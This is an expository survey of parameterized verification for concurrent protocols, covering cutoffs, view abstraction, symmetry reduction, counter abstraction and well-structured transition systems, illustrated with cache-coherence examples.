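NL-complete problems are the hardest that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in logarithmic memory, and P-complete problems are the hardest solvable in polynomial time. For a single agent with several counters and no zero tests, reaching a state is EXPSPACE-complete. Allowing any number of agents makes the problem easier, again because of saturation. If one agent can raise a counter from zero, a thousand agents can raise it to a thousand. The algorithm can therefore treat that counter as inexhaustible, so that every operation on it is always possible, and look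 for the next counter that an agent can now raise. With k counters, it finishes after at most k rounds.

The lower complexity depends on the counter starting at zero. If it starts at 1, the first agent to decrease it differs from the others and can act as a leader, which raises the complexity. Programmers call these counters semaphores, and a semaphore that starts at 1 works as a lock.

In *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data*, Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2026) study agents that handle values from an infinite set, such as names or keys. Each agent has local registers, and all agents share others. Agents can copy values, test them for equality, and store an arbitrary value in a local register. Deciding whether some agent can reach a given program location is PSPACE-complete. If every arbitrary value must be *fresh*, meaning different from all constants and all previously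 chosen values, the problem is undecidable, even with two shared and two local registers.

Freshness defeats the copycat, because a double cannot draw the same value as the original. Abdulla and colleagues use this to elect a leader without a lock. The shared registers r1 and r2 start at 0, and each candidate goes through four steps:

1. It draws a fresh value as its identity.
2. It checks that r1 is 0, then writes its identity there.
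3. It checks that r2 is 0, then writes 1 there.
4. It checks that r1 still holds its own identity. If so, it is the leader.

A check and the write after it are separate moves, so several candidates may find r1 empty and overwrite one another. Let L be the first to pass the last check. A candidate that wrote to r1 before L fails step 4 because its identity there has been overwritten. One that writes to r1 after L has passed fails step 3 because r2 is already set. L, now the leader, arranges helpers in a chain, each of which stores a message and the identity of its successor. The chain works as a queue, and a finite program with a perfect unbounded queue can compute whatever a Turing machine can.

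With fresh values and only one shared register, the problem is PSPACE-complete. With only one local register per agent, it is decidable, but deciding it takes time that grows faster than any primitive recursive function. Unreliable communication also helps with decidability. *Parameterized Broadcast Networks with Registers* (2023) covers agents that attach values from their registers to broadcasts that may get lost. Coverability is decidable in this model, although the values can serve as identities. It is NP-complete if each agent has a single register, but with more registers its complexity is far above the Ackermannian class.

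## When does checking a few agents settle the matter for any number?

In some classes of systems, any fault in a large instance provably also occurs in a small one, so an ordinary model checker can verify every size by searching a few small instances. Aminof and colleagues define the *cutoff*, the size at which the search can stop, relative to a family of graphs, a class of templates and a class of specifications. A number c is a cutoff if, for every template and specification in those classes, the specification holds at all sizes exactly when it holds at all sizes up to c.

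The definition requires one number that works for the whole class. For a single template and formula, a suitable number always exists. It is the smallest size at which the formula fails, or 1 if the formula never fails. But finding this number requires already knowing whether the formula ever fails. A useful theorem gives c in advance, for instance from the number of quantifiers in the formula or the number of states in the template. A class with a cutoff is decidable because only finitely many finite searches are needed, so an undecidable class cannot have one.

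In work on rendezvous networks, "cutoff" can also mean a number such that every crowd with at least that many agents can bring all of them into a target state. If the only move is for two idle agents to meet and both become finished, an even crowd can finish completely but an odd one cannot, so there is no cutoff. If a finished agent can also meet an idle one and make it finished, every crowd of two or more can finish, and the cutoff is 2. The synchronization problem in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* is weaker because it only requires that some crowd can finish.

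### Rings with a bare token

In Emerson and Namjoshi's rings, one token that carries no data travels clockwise from an arbitrary agent. The template never terminates and alternates between receiving and sending the token, so an agent that holds the token must eventually pass it on. For specifications without X, the cutoff depends only on how the formula refers to agents. In the table, i + 1 is the agent clockwise from i, and g is any formula without quantifiers over agents.

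| Form of the property | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| ∀i. g(i) | Every agent that tries to enter its critical section eventually does | 2 |
| ∀i. g(i, i + 1) | Neighbours who share a fork never eat at the same time | 3 |
| ∀i ≠ j. g(i, j) | No two agents are ever in their critical sections together | 4 |
| ∀i ≠ j. g(i, i + 1, j) | The agents take turns in cyclic order | 5 |

These numbers do not depend on the template. Checking a ring of four agents is enough to decide mutual exclusion whether the template has five states or five thousand, although the search takes longer for the larger template.

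The proof for pairs of agents shrinks a large ring to a ring of four.

1. Rotating a ring changes nothing, so it is enough to consider agent 0 together with each other agent j.
2. The remaining agents form two stretches, one on each side between 0 and j. Either stretch may be empty.
3. A single agent replaces each stretch that is not empty.
4. A configuration of the large ring matches one of the small ring if agents 0 and j have the same local states in both and the token is in the corresponding place: at 0, at j, or in the same stretch.

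It remains to show that the two rings can imitate each other. If agent 0 or j changes its state or sends the token, its counterpart can do the same. If agent 0 receives the token in one ring, the token in the other ring is somewhere in the stretch before agent 0. Whoever holds it there must eventually send it, and the agents ahead must eventually wait to receive it, so the token can move up to agent 0. The formula cannot refer to the agents in the stretch, so these extra steps only repeat the same configuration of agents 0 and j, and the number of repetitions doesn't affect whether a formula without X is true. The two rings therefore satisfy the same formulas about agents 0 and j.

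The cutoff is the number of agents that the formula mentions plus the greatest possible number of stretches of other agents between them, which gives 1 + 1, 2 + 1, 2 + 2 and 3 + 2 in the four rows. A ring of three is too small for arbitrary pairs because any two of its agents are neighbors, so the token always passes directly from one to the other. In a ring of four, the token never passes directly between agents on opposite sides.

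If the token carries a value, the agents in a stretch can store a counter whose limit depends on the length of the stretch, so the proof fails, as it must given the undecidability result. *Parameterized Model Checking of Ring-Based Message Passing Systems* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2004) shows that cutoffs still exist if the token's value can change only a bounded number of times, and applies them to leader election. According to Aminof and colleagues, these results require deterministic templates and formulas about at most two agents, or at most one if the ring is two-way, and the cutoffs grow with the size of the template.

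### From rings to other graphs

Edmund Clarke and colleagues extended the method to arbitrary graphs in *Verification by Network Decomposition* (2004). If a formula mentions k agents, the relevant facts about the graph are which of those agents share an edge and which are connected by a path through agents the formula does not mention. For each k there are only finitely many such patterns, so for properties of single runs it is enough to check finitely many graphs with at most 2k agents and combine the results. As Clarke and colleagues acknowledged, the theorem gives no effective way to find the right combination for a given family of graphs.

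Formulas that describe branching between runs can distinguish more graphs, because they can refer to the routes still open to the token. Clarke and colleagues found a family of graphs and a single template with no cutoff for such formulas, even if they mention only two agents. For every c there is a formula that is true up to size c and false beyond it, but it nests the operators "on every run" and "on some run" c deep. Aminof and colleagues showed that a cutoff exists for every family of graphs if the nesting is limited to a fixed depth d and agents cannot choose the token's direction. Their proof merges agents from which the token has the same kinds of route to the agents in the formula.

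For formulas that begin with k universal quantifiers, the cutoff in a clique is k + 1. The token can go straight from any agent not mentioned in the formula to any mentioned one, so a single agent can stand in for all the unmentioned ones. Stars also have cutoff k + 1, and one-way and two-way rings have cutoff 2k. These cutoffs hold at any nesting depth, if we ignore runs in which the token stops visiting some agent.

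The cutoff for rings can fail if a formula mixes "for all" and "there is". For example, the formula "there are two agents such that every agent is one of them or next to one of them" has three quantifiers, so 2k is 6. It is true in a ring of six, where two opposite agents and their neighbours make up the whole ring, but false in a ring of seven, because two agents and their neighbours number at most six. An earlier paper had stated the cutoff 2k for such formulas too, and Aminof and colleagues corrected it with this example.

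A cutoff can exist without being computable. For some contrived families of graphs, formulas with k quantifiers have a cutoff for every k, but no algorithm can calculate it from k, so verification can remain undecidable for formulas with any number of quantifiers. In their 2017 study of rendezvous systems, Aminof and colleagues gave computable cutoffs for bare tokens on families of graphs, such as rings, stars and cliques, that can be generated by repeating fixed operations.

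*Model Checking Parameterised Multi-token Systems* (2016) extends verification to several tokens, under restrictions on the template. It uses a composition theorem, which reduces reasoning about a compound system to reasoning about its parts. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) addresses waiting times, because "eventually" allows an agent to wait arbitrarily long. It defines a form of fairness in which every agent receives the token at least once within any b steps. In many cases, one can adapt the cutoff proofs to also preserve the existence of a bound on the wait.

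### One witness for each local state

For guarded protocols, the cutoffs of Emerson and Kahlon can depend on the template. If all guards are disjunctive and the template has |Q| local states, the cutoff for properties of a single agent is |Q| + 2. This number does not include the distinguished controller, if there is one.

To see why, suppose that some agent in a large crowd violates the property. A small crowd can reproduce its behaviour with three kinds of copies:

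- one agent repeats all the moves of the agent that violates the property;
- for each local state q that anyone ever occupies, one witness repeats the moves of the first agent to reach q, and then stays there;
- one agent repeats the moves of an agent that never stops moving, so that the small run is infinite too.

Whenever an agent in the large crowd satisfied a disjunctive guard, the small crowd already has a witness in that agent's state, so every copied move is possible. In the other direction, a large crowd can reproduce any run of a small one by leaving its extra agents in the initial state. A ladder with a hundred rungs has 101 local states, counting the foot, so its cutoff, |Q| + 2, is 103, just above the hundred agents at which its fault appears. Aminof and colleagues proved that this cutoff is tight, meaning no smaller number works for all templates with |Q| states.

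Conjunctive guards need a different argument because removing agents can only make a move easier. If every guard lists the initial state, extra agents can wait there without blocking anyone. Jacobs and Sakr, in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, report Emerson and Kahlon's cutoff of k + 1 for formulas about k agents. Their example is a protocol for shared data in which each agent is in its initial state, waiting to read, reading, waiting to write or writing. An agent may start reading if no other agent is writing, and may start writing if no other agent is reading or writing. The requirement that nobody writes while another agent reads or writes concerns two agents, so checking it with three is enough.

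Three agents may be too few to reveal a global deadlock, in which no agent can move, because removing agents may remove the ones that block the others. For each state occupied in the deadlock, the small system therefore needs one agent if the large system has exactly one there, and two if it has several, because an agent may be blocked by another agent in its own state but never by itself. This gives at most 2|Q| agents, or 2|Q| + 1 if there is also a distinguished one.

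A cutoff that takes only the number of states into account is often larger than necessary, since agents affect one another only through the guards. Jacobs and Sakr start from 2|Q| and subtract

- 2 for every state that an agent can always leave;
- 2 for every remaining state that never blocks anyone;
- 1 for every state still remaining that does not block other agents in the same state.

In a system of readers and writers, agents can always leave the initial, reading and writing states, and the two waiting states block nobody. The formula gives 10 − 6 − 4 = 0, so a global deadlock is impossible for any number of agents. We can confirm this directly, since only a reader or a writer can block a waiting agent, and both can always move on.

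A local deadlock, in which one agent is stuck forever while others continue, is harder to detect. If each guard excludes only one state, the small system needs the stuck agent, one agent in each state that blocks it, and one agent that keeps moving. But the writer's guard excludes two states, and two readers can block the writer forever by taking turns so that one is always reading, though neither stays in place. Jacobs and Sakr found cutoffs for some templates with such guards, including this one, but proved that a cutoff for arbitrary conjunctive guards must grow at least quadratically with the size of the template.

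### Rendezvous, and the price of a cutoff

Systems with rendezvous may have no cutoff, even in a clique without a leader. Aminof and colleagues proved this with a template that lets one agent go back and forth n times between two states when there are n + 1 agents, but not when there are fewer. In one such template, an agent in q1 sends a message to another agent in q1 and moves to q2, while the receiver goes to a dead state. The sender can then return to q1 by itself.

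Each round trip uses up one agent, so six round trips require seven agents. "No agent ever makes six round trips" is therefore true up to six agents and false from seven on. For any proposed cutoff c, the same claim about c round trips is true up to size c and false at size c + 1. A formula can express this claim without the "next" operator X by nesting "until". Verification is still decidable, because German and Sistla's procedure for leaderless rendezvous does not need a cutoff.

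Even where a cutoff exists, checking every instance up to it may not be the fastest method. For disjunctive guards with one controller, Aminof and colleagues compared the largest instance that the cutoff requires with a single finite automaton that accepts the behaviours of one agent in crowds of all sizes. If the controller has |C| states and the users' template has |Q|, the instance can have |C| · |Q|^(|Q|+2) configurations, while the automaton has on the order of |C|² · 2^|Q| states. With ten user states, that is 10¹² · |C| configurations against about 1,000 · |C|² automaton states. As in the witness argument, the automaton only has to track which states some agent has reached, not where each agent is, and ten states have only 1,024 subsets.

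### Finding the cutoff during the search

Without a cutoff theorem for the class, finding no fault with up to ten agents does not prove that a protocol is correct for every number of agents, as the ladder shows. This is true even if larger sizes have stopped producing new local states. In the row that simulates a Turing machine, the accepting state may first appear at a much larger size than all the others.

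Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, in *All for the Price of Few*, report strong empirical evidence that faults usually appear in small instances. They turn this observation into a proof method by testing, during the search, whether the information collected so far covers all larger sizes. Alexander Kaiser, Daniel Kroening and Thomas Wahl had earlier detected cutoffs dynamically for threads with shared variables, in *Dynamic Cutoff Detection in Parameterized Concurrent Programs* (2010). Their method searches with more and more threads and tests a condition that guarantees that additional threads cannot reach any new state. If the test is inconclusive, a coverability query can settle the question.

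The method of Abdulla and colleagues is called *view abstraction*. A view is what remains of a configuration if we keep at most k of its agents and ignore the others. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the method does two things:

1. It searches the actual instances of size k for a bad configuration. If it finds one, the protocol is unsafe.
2. It collects a set of views, starting with those of the initial configurations. It considers every configuration that can be assembled from views in the set, performs all possible moves, and adds the views that result. When no move adds a new view, the set covers every reachable configuration of every size. If no bad configuration can be assembled from it, the protocol is safe.

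If neither step gives an answer, k increases by one. The second step only needs to consider configurations with at most k + 1 agents, although infinitely many can be assembled from the views. A move that affects a view depends on the agents in that view and, in most of the systems considered, on at most one more agent, such as the sender of a broadcast or the witness for a disjunctive guard.

In the three-state cache protocol, for example, each cache is invalid (I), shared (S) or modified (M). With k = 1, the set of views soon contains all three. These views can be combined into unsafe configurations such as MM, so the method cannot prove the protocol safe and increases k to 2.

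Now the set starts with I and II. Three invalid caches, III, can be assembled from these views. A read turns III into IIS and a write turns it into IIM, which adds the views S, M, IS and IM. A read from IIS leads to ISS, which adds SS. No new views appear after that, because a write leaves one M and turns all other caches into I, while a read turns every M into S. The pairs in the final set are II, IS, IM and SS. Every bad configuration contains MM or SM, so none can be assembled, and the protocol is safe for any number of caches. With the faulty silent-write rule added, the search of actual instances finds the fault at k = 2.

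The faultless protocol has no bad configuration at size 2 either, but that alone proves nothing about size 3. The proof works because no move, at any size, can add to the set of views.

The set may also include views that no actual run produces, because views that fit together need not come from the same run. A safe protocol can then appear unsafe until k is large enough to exclude these views. For agents in a line, views also record the agents' order, which matters if an agent checks only those on its left. Abdulla and colleagues proved that the method always finishes for a large class of systems, including Petri nets, which are equivalent to vector addition systems. It is not guaranteed to finish in general, since it also accepts systems for which safety is undecidable. In their experiments, it finished on every benchmark and usually needed to inspect only three or four agents.

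## What is saved by treating agents as interchangeable?

Cutoffs and view abstraction both rely on searching small instances, but even a small instance can have a great many configurations. Many of them differ only in which agent is in which state. If one of three caches is modified and the other two are invalid, the configuration is (M, I, I), (I, M, I) or (I, I, M). Whatever can happen from one of these can happen from the others, with the caches renamed. *Symmetry reduction* searches only one of them.

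Two configurations belong to the same *orbit* if a permitted renaming of the agents turns one into the other. The search replaces each configuration it reaches with a single representative of its orbit and continues only if that representative is new, so it never builds the full set of configurations. *Better Verification Through Symmetry* (Ip and Dill, 1993) proved that for symmetric safety properties and deadlocks, this search finds an error if and only if the full search would. If a move leads from C to D, the same move with the agents renamed leads from the renamed C to the renamed D, so every run through representatives corresponds to a run of the real system.

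### What the system and the property must satisfy

Agents are interchangeable only if renaming them turns every possible move into another possible move. Agents running the same program can fail this condition. For example, if the agent with the lower number wins every tie, swapping two agents changes who wins. Ip and Dill made the condition easy to check by adding a special data type for names to the verifier Murφ's protocol language. A program may copy these names, test whether two are equal and use them to look up table entries, but it may not do arithmetic with them, test which is larger or refer to a particular one. Renaming must also change names stored elsewhere. If the memory has a record that cache 1 holds a block, swapping caches 1 and 2 must change that record to cache 2.

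The property must also be symmetric. In *Symmetry and Model Checking*, Emerson and Sistla (1996) describe n agents, each either noncritical or critical, where an agent may become critical only if no other agent is. There are n + 1 reachable configurations but only two orbits, "nobody is critical" and "one agent is critical". Mutual exclusion treats all agents alike, so checking one configuration from each orbit is enough.

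Treating all agents as interchangeable can give the wrong answer for a property that names one agent, such as "agent 1 becomes critical again and again". If the configuration with agent 1 critical represents the second orbit, the reduced system alternates between its two configurations, and the property appears true. In the real system it is false for n ≥ 2, because agent 2 may be the only one that ever enters the critical section. A correct check can treat only agents 2 to n as interchangeable. This gives three orbits, since "agent 1 is critical" and "another agent is critical" are separate, and the search finds the run in which agent 1 never enters.

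The property "every agent becomes critical again and again" is symmetric as a whole, but its parts, one for each agent, are not. Emerson and Sistla's theorem requires the renamings to preserve the relevant parts of the formula as well, so they check the parts separately. If all agents start in the same state and are fully interchangeable, checking the part about agent 1 is enough, because the others follow by renaming. Under these conditions the reduced system satisfies a formula exactly when the full system does, even if the formula uses the "next" operator X, because each step of one system corresponds to a single step of the other.

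### How much smaller the search becomes

If all agents are interchangeable, the orbits are the counter vectors. With n agents and k local states, there are kⁿ configurations, but the number of counter vectors is

C(n + k − 1, k − 1),

the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from n + k − 1. To see why, write the n agents in a row, sorted by state, and separate the k groups with k − 1 dividers. A counter vector corresponds to a choice of positions for the dividers. Twenty agents with three states need two dividers among 22 positions, which gives 22 · 21 / 2 = 231 counter vectors in place of 3.5 billion configurations.

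For a fixed template, the number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of agents n, while the number of counter vectors grows only polynomially. The saving is much smaller for a few agents with many states, because at most n! configurations share a counter vector. With four agents and a thousand local states per agent, there are 10¹² configurations and about 42 billion counter vectors.

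A fixed arrangement of agents permits fewer renamings. A two-way ring of n agents has only 2n symmetries, its rotations and reflections, so a ring of twenty agents with three states each has at least 87 million orbits. A row can only be reversed, even though the agents inside it all have similar surroundings. Namjoshi and Trefler (2012) combine such local similarities with reasoning about each agent and its neighbours to obtain proofs that hold for all sizes.

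### Finding the representative

With full symmetry, sorting the agents by state gives the representative. If only rotations are allowed, a program can try all n of them and keep the alphabetically first result. Partial symmetry can be much harder because there may be too many renamings to try, and sorting would use renamings that are not allowed.

Suppose there is one agent for each pair of cities, and its state records whether a road joins them. The permitted renamings are those that come from renaming the cities. With 20 cities there are 190 agents and about 2.4 · 10¹⁸ renamings. Two configurations are in the same orbit exactly if their road maps have the same shape. Deciding this is the graph isomorphism problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. *Exploiting symmetry in temporal logic model checking* (Clarke, Filkorn and Jha, 1993) showed that recognising orbits is at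 least as hard as this problem in general. *Symmetry Reductions in Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and colleagues) reports that finding the alphabetically first member of an orbit is NP-hard.

A search can avoid some of the work of computing a unique representative for each orbit by storing several instead. It then repeats some steps but still gives the right answer. In one of Ip and Dill's tests on a cache protocol with three processors, the full search visited 91,254 states in 23 minutes. Computing a unique representative each time reduced the count to 7,741 states but took 4.5 hours, while a faster method that allowed duplicates visited 9,002 states in 13 minutes.

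### One size at a time

Symmetry reduction makes each instance smaller but still leaves infinitely many instances to check. Searching all 231 counter vectors for twenty agents does not prove the system correct for twenty-one agents, which have 253.

Ip and Dill found that symmetry can remove the limit on the number of possible data values. Three caches and the memory can hold at most four different values of one block at a time. If the protocol only copies values, all that matters is which of the four copies are equal, so even infinitely many possible values give finitely many orbits. This argument does not work for the number of caches, because each additional cache adds an entry to the configuration.

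### Counting none, one and many

*Counter abstraction* covers all sizes with one finite model by replacing the exact number of agents in each local state with "none", "one" or "many", where "many" means two or more. Pnueli, Xu and Zuck developed it into a method for proving liveness as well as safety in *Liveness with (0, 1, ∞)-Counter Abstraction* (2002). Adding an agent to a state turns none into one and one into many, while many stays many. Removing an agent turns one into none, but many may become either one or many. The abstract model includes both possibilities because it doesn't record whether there were exactly two agents or more than two.

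Abstract states of the three-state cache protocol are written here as (invalid, shared, modified). Every system with at least two caches starts as (many, 0, 0), and applying the read and write rules until no new states appear gives eight abstract states.

| State | After a read | After a write |
|---|---|---|
| (many, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) or (many, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) or (many, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, many, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
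| (many, 1, 0) | (1, many, 0) or (many, many, 0) | (many, 0, 1) |
| (0, many, 0) | no invalid cache to read | (1, 0, 1) or (many, 0, 1) |
| (1, many, 0) | (0, many, 0) | (many, 0, 1) |
| (many, many, 0) | (1, many, 0) or (many, many, 0) | (many, 0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, many, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| (many, 0, 1) | (1, many, 0) or (many, many, 0) | (many, 0, 1) |

A single cache adds the states (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). None of the eleven states has two modified caches or a modified cache alongside a shared one. Every move of a real system has a counterpart in the abstract model, so the protocol is safe for any number of caches. Unlike the proof by hand, this one doesn't require anyone to notice a pattern.

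The abstract model also allows runs that no real system has. It can go from (many, many, 0), which needs at least four caches, through (1, many, 0) and (0, many, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which describes exactly two. The extra runs don't affect the result here because none of them reaches a bad state.

### False loops

Extra runs are a greater problem for liveness. In the real protocol, reads cannot go on forever without a write, because each read leaves one fewer invalid cache and none remain after at most n reads. In the abstract model, a read can lead from (many, many, 0) back to the same state, because many minus one may still be many. Repeating this step gives an infinite run without writes, which looks like a counterexample to a property that holds at every size.

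Pnueli and colleagues exclude such loops by adding fairness conditions that every real system satisfies. The model records which state agents leave and which they enter at each step. Since the number of agents is finite, agents can leave a state infinitely often only if agents also enter it infinitely often. Only a write makes a cache invalid, so the condition rules out loops in which invalid caches keep reading and no cache ever writes. German and Sistla's equations for leaderless rendezvous use the same balance between entering and leaving.

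Ordinary fairness assumptions also need careful translation into the abstract system. Suppose that every agent that enters its critical section eventually leaves it. Pnueli and colleagues derive from this that the number of agents in the critical section cannot stay at one forever. One agent cannot leave and another enter in a single step, so if the count is one before and after a step, the same agent is still inside. This condition is stronger than "infinitely often, some agent is outside the critical section", which is of little use because some agent is almost always outside.

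Even with these conditions, the counts alone can prove only that some waiting agent eventually enters, not that every one does. To prove the stronger claim, Pnueli and colleagues track one agent's exact state and count only the others. Since the agents are interchangeable, a proof about that agent applies to all of them.

### The view from one agent

Counter abstraction requires finite-state, fully symmetric agents. The agents in Lamport's bakery algorithm for mutual exclusion are neither. An agent that wants to enter its critical section draws a number higher than any in use, and the agent with the lowest number goes first. The numbers can grow without limit, and the agents' identities break ties.

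In *Environment Abstraction for Parameterized Verification*, Clarke, Talupur and Veith introduced *environment abstraction*, which describes the system from the point of view of one *reference agent*. The abstract state gives the reference agent's place in the program. For each place another agent could be in, and each relation its data could have to the reference agent's data, the state also records whether at least one such agent exists. For the bakery algorithm, the relation is whether the other agent's number is lower, equal or higher, so the model does not need the actual numbers. A program with three places and one yes-or-no comparison needs six such records, so it has at most 3 · 2⁶ = 192 abstract states.

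The cache protocol has no data to compare, so it is enough to know the reference cache's state and which states occur among the others. With at least two caches, the initial state is (I; {I}), where the reference cache and all the others are invalid. If the reference cache writes, the state becomes (M; {I}). If another cache writes, it becomes (I; {M}) when there are only two caches and (I; {I, M}) when there are more. The remaining reachable states are (S; {I}), (I; {S}), (I; {I, S}), (S; {S}) and (S; {I, S}). The reference cache does not conflict with another cache in any of these nine states. Since any cache can be the reference, no two caches ever conflict. Distinguishing "none" from "at least one" is enough here because the reference cache is one member of any conflicting pair, and the abstract state includes whether there is a second.

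Clarke and colleagues proved that if a safety or liveness property holds in the abstract model, it holds for any number of agents. They borrowed the balance conditions from counter abstraction to remove false loops. Their model assumes that an agent can check all the others in one indivisible step, but a real program usually reads their variables one by one, and other agents may move between reads. They report that an extension of the method removes this assumption.

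### When the answer is no

If a search with exact counts reaches a bad counter vector, the protocol has a real bug, because the counts add up to the number of agents and the path to the vector is a run of that instance. Symmetry reduction also finds only real bugs when the property is symmetric. An abstract model, however, may reach a bad state even when the protocol has no bug.

Suppose a controller collects tickets from other agents and raises an alarm when it receives a third. Exactly two agents hold tickets at the start, whatever the size of the system, so the alarm can never go off. In the abstract model, the number of ticket holders is "many", and it can still be "many" after the controller has collected three tickets, so the model reaches the alarm.

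An engineer who gets such an answer can try to reproduce the run in real instances. If this fails, finer counts may help. Counting none, one, two and "three or more" removes the false alarm. But a system with three tickets and an alarm at the fourth still produces a false alarm in the finer model, and there is a similar example for every fixed limit.

Exact counts of the agents in each state avoid false alarms, but with no limit on the number of agents, there are infinitely many counter vectors. Something other than a finite state space must therefore guarantee that a search ends.

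## How can infinitely many configurations be searched in finite time?

A search can cover infinitely many counter vectors if it handles them in batches. The three-state cache protocol has infinitely many bad vectors, but they are exactly the vectors at least as large, entry by entry, as (0, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 1), so these two vectors describe the whole bad set.

For vectors u and v of the same length, u ≤ v means that no entry of u exceeds the matching entry of v. Thus (0, 1, 1) ≤ (5, 1, 2), while (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) are incomparable. A set of vectors is *upward closed* if, whenever it contains u, it also contains every v with u ≤ v. The bad set in a coverability question is always upward closed, because adding agents to a bad configuration leaves it bad. A search can work backwards from this set and store each set it reaches as a list of its smallest members. This works only if the list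 is always finite and the search eventually stops producing new members.

### Dickson's lemma

An ordering is a *well-quasi-order* if every infinite sequence contains an earlier element that is less than or equal to a later one. The natural numbers have this property because a sequence without such a pair would have to decrease at every step, and natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The integers lack it because the sequence 0, −1, −2, … decreases forever.

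Dickson's lemma states that vectors of k natural numbers are well-quasi-ordered too. This is less obvious, because one entry may grow while another shrinks. Schmitz and Schnoebelen (2014), in *The Power of Well-Structured Systems*, prove it by thinning out the sequence:

1. Any infinite sequence of natural numbers contains an infinite subsequence that never decreases. To find one, take the smallest number, then the smallest of those after it, and so on.
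2. Given an infinite sequence of vectors, keep an infinite subsequence in which the first entries never decrease.
3. From this subsequence, keep another in which the second entries never decrease. The first entries still don't decrease.
4. After k rounds, no entry ever decreases, so any two of the remaining vectors form a rise.

It follows that an upward-closed set has finitely many minimal vectors. No minimal vector is below another, so infinitely many of them would form an infinite sequence in which no vector is below a later one, which is impossible.

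It also follows that a growing chain of upward-closed sets must eventually stop growing. Esparza and Kreiker (2010) show this in *Three Case Studies on Verification of Infinite-State Systems* by taking the union of all the sets in the chain. The union is upward closed, so it has finitely many minimal vectors, and each of them enters the chain at some stage. Once all of them have entered, the current set contains everything above them, which is the whole union.

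### The backward algorithm

A system is a *well-structured transition system* if its configurations are well-quasi-ordered and larger configurations can imitate smaller ones. The second condition, *monotonicity*, means that if c can move to c′, then every configuration above c can move to some configuration at or above c′. *From Well Structured Transition Systems to Program Verification* (2020) separates this mathematical definition from the further assumptions that an algorithm needs. Abdulla, in *Well (and Better) Quasi-Ordered Transition Systems*, lists three such assumptions for safety. A program must be able to

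- compare any two configurations;
- compute, for any configuration c, the minimal configurations from which one move leads to c or above it;
- check whether any initial configuration is at or above c.

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Start with the list of minimal bad configurations. If an initial configuration is at or above one of them, the system is unsafe.
2. For each configuration on the list, compute the minimal configurations from which one move leads to it or above it.
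3. Discard those that are at or above a configuration already on the list, and add the rest.
4. If nothing was left to add, the system is safe.
5. If an initial configuration is at or above a new entry, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, return to step 2.

By monotonicity, if a configuration c can move into an upward-closed set, so can every configuration above c. The set of predecessors is therefore also upward closed, so a list of its minimal members describes it exactly and the search gives no false alarms. The search must also finish, because no new entry in the list is at or above an older one, and a well-quasi-order allows no infinite sequence of this kind.

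According to *On the Length of Strongly Monotone Descending Chains over ℕᵈ* (2023), the algorithm seems to have first appeared in work on vector addition systems that can also reset their counters to zero, and was later rediscovered. Abdulla, Čerāns, Jonsson and Tsay published the general framework in 1996, and Finkel and Schnoebelen surveyed its many uses in *Well-structured transition systems everywhere!* (2001).

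### The search on the cache protocol

For the correct three-state protocol, the search ends immediately. A read leaves no modified cache, and a write leaves one modified cache and no shared ones. Neither move can produce a bad vector, so (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) have no predecessors. No initial vector (n, 0, 0) is at or above either of them, so the protocol is safe for any number of caches.

In the faulty variant with silent writes, the list grows.

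| Round | Added to the list | Move towards the bad set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) | already bad |
| 1 | (0, 2, 0) | a silent write leads to (0, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | a read leads from either to (0, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | a read leads to (1, 1, 0), a write to (1, 0, 1) |

The search also finds vectors that it discards. For example, a silent write leads from (0, 3, 0) to (0, 2, 1), which is above (0, 2, 0). But (0, 3, 0) is itself above (0, 2, 0), so it adds nothing.

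The vector (2, 0, 0) is initial, so the variant is unsafe, and following the table back up gives the two-cache failure already found by hand. Every run from an initial vector to a bad one takes at least three moves, because the list after round r describes exactly the configurations from which the system can become bad within r moves. The six vectors in the table are all the ways to distribute two caches over three states, so the variant can reach a bad configuration from any configuration with at least two caches.

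Esparza and Kreiker run the search on the four-state MESI protocol, in which a cache is modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. In their version, a shared or invalid cache that writes becomes exclusive, and if it writes again it silently becomes modified. A configuration is bad if it contains a modified cache and another valid cache. The first round adds configurations with an exclusive cache and another exclusive or shared one, since a silent write by the exclusive cache would lead to a bad configuration. The second round adds nothing. The proof must therefore show that an exclusive cache, like a modified one, is the only valid cache.

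### Why broadcast fits

Esparza and colleagues used the backward algorithm to prove safety decidable for broadcast protocols. An earlier procedure by Emerson and Namjoshi may run forever. Broadcast preserves monotonicity even though additional agents have to react to every message. Those agents only change state and do not disappear or stop others from moving, so the configuration after the broadcast still contains all the agents the smaller system would have, in the same states, plus the additional ones.

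Conjunctive guards and tests for whether a state is empty break monotonicity, because one agent in the wrong state can block a move.

Monotonicity guarantees that the search finishes, but a search can also finish without it. Esparza and Kreiker report that Delzanno's backward searches finished on every cache protocol he tried, including some that were not monotonic.

### Where the argument stops

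Dickson's lemma applies to growing chains of upward-closed sets, but liveness leads to shrinking ones. Let R_k be the set of configurations from which a protocol can make at least k moves. Each R_k is upward closed, and a configuration that belongs to all of them has an infinite run, because only finitely many moves are available at each step. But the sets R_1, R_2, R_3 and so on may keep shrinking forever. If caches could only read, for example, R_k would consist of the vectors with at least k invalid caches. No vector belongs to all these sets, so no infinite run exists, but computing finitely many of them would not prove this. No algorithm can decide whether an infinite run exists for broadcast protocols in general.

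The problem is easier for a single starting configuration. This case is of interest when agents can create new agents, so their number may grow without limit. Schmitz and Schnoebelen explore all runs from that configuration until each has either ended or reached a configuration at least as large as an earlier one in the same run. In the second case an infinite run exists, because the system can repeat the moves between the two configurations indefinitely.

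The search fails for a different reason when the target requires an exact count. For example, the set of vectors with no invalid cache is not upward closed, because adding an invalid cache to one of its vectors gives a vector outside the set. A vector one move before this set may have one invalid cache, and a vector k moves before it may have k, so the search would add new vectors forever. No algorithm can decide such targets for every broadcast protocol. In the broadcast simulation of a two-counter machine, every wrong guess that a counter is zero leaves an agent in the dead state. An algorithm that decided whether some number of agents can reach the halting instruction with no agent in the dead state would therefore solve the halting problem.

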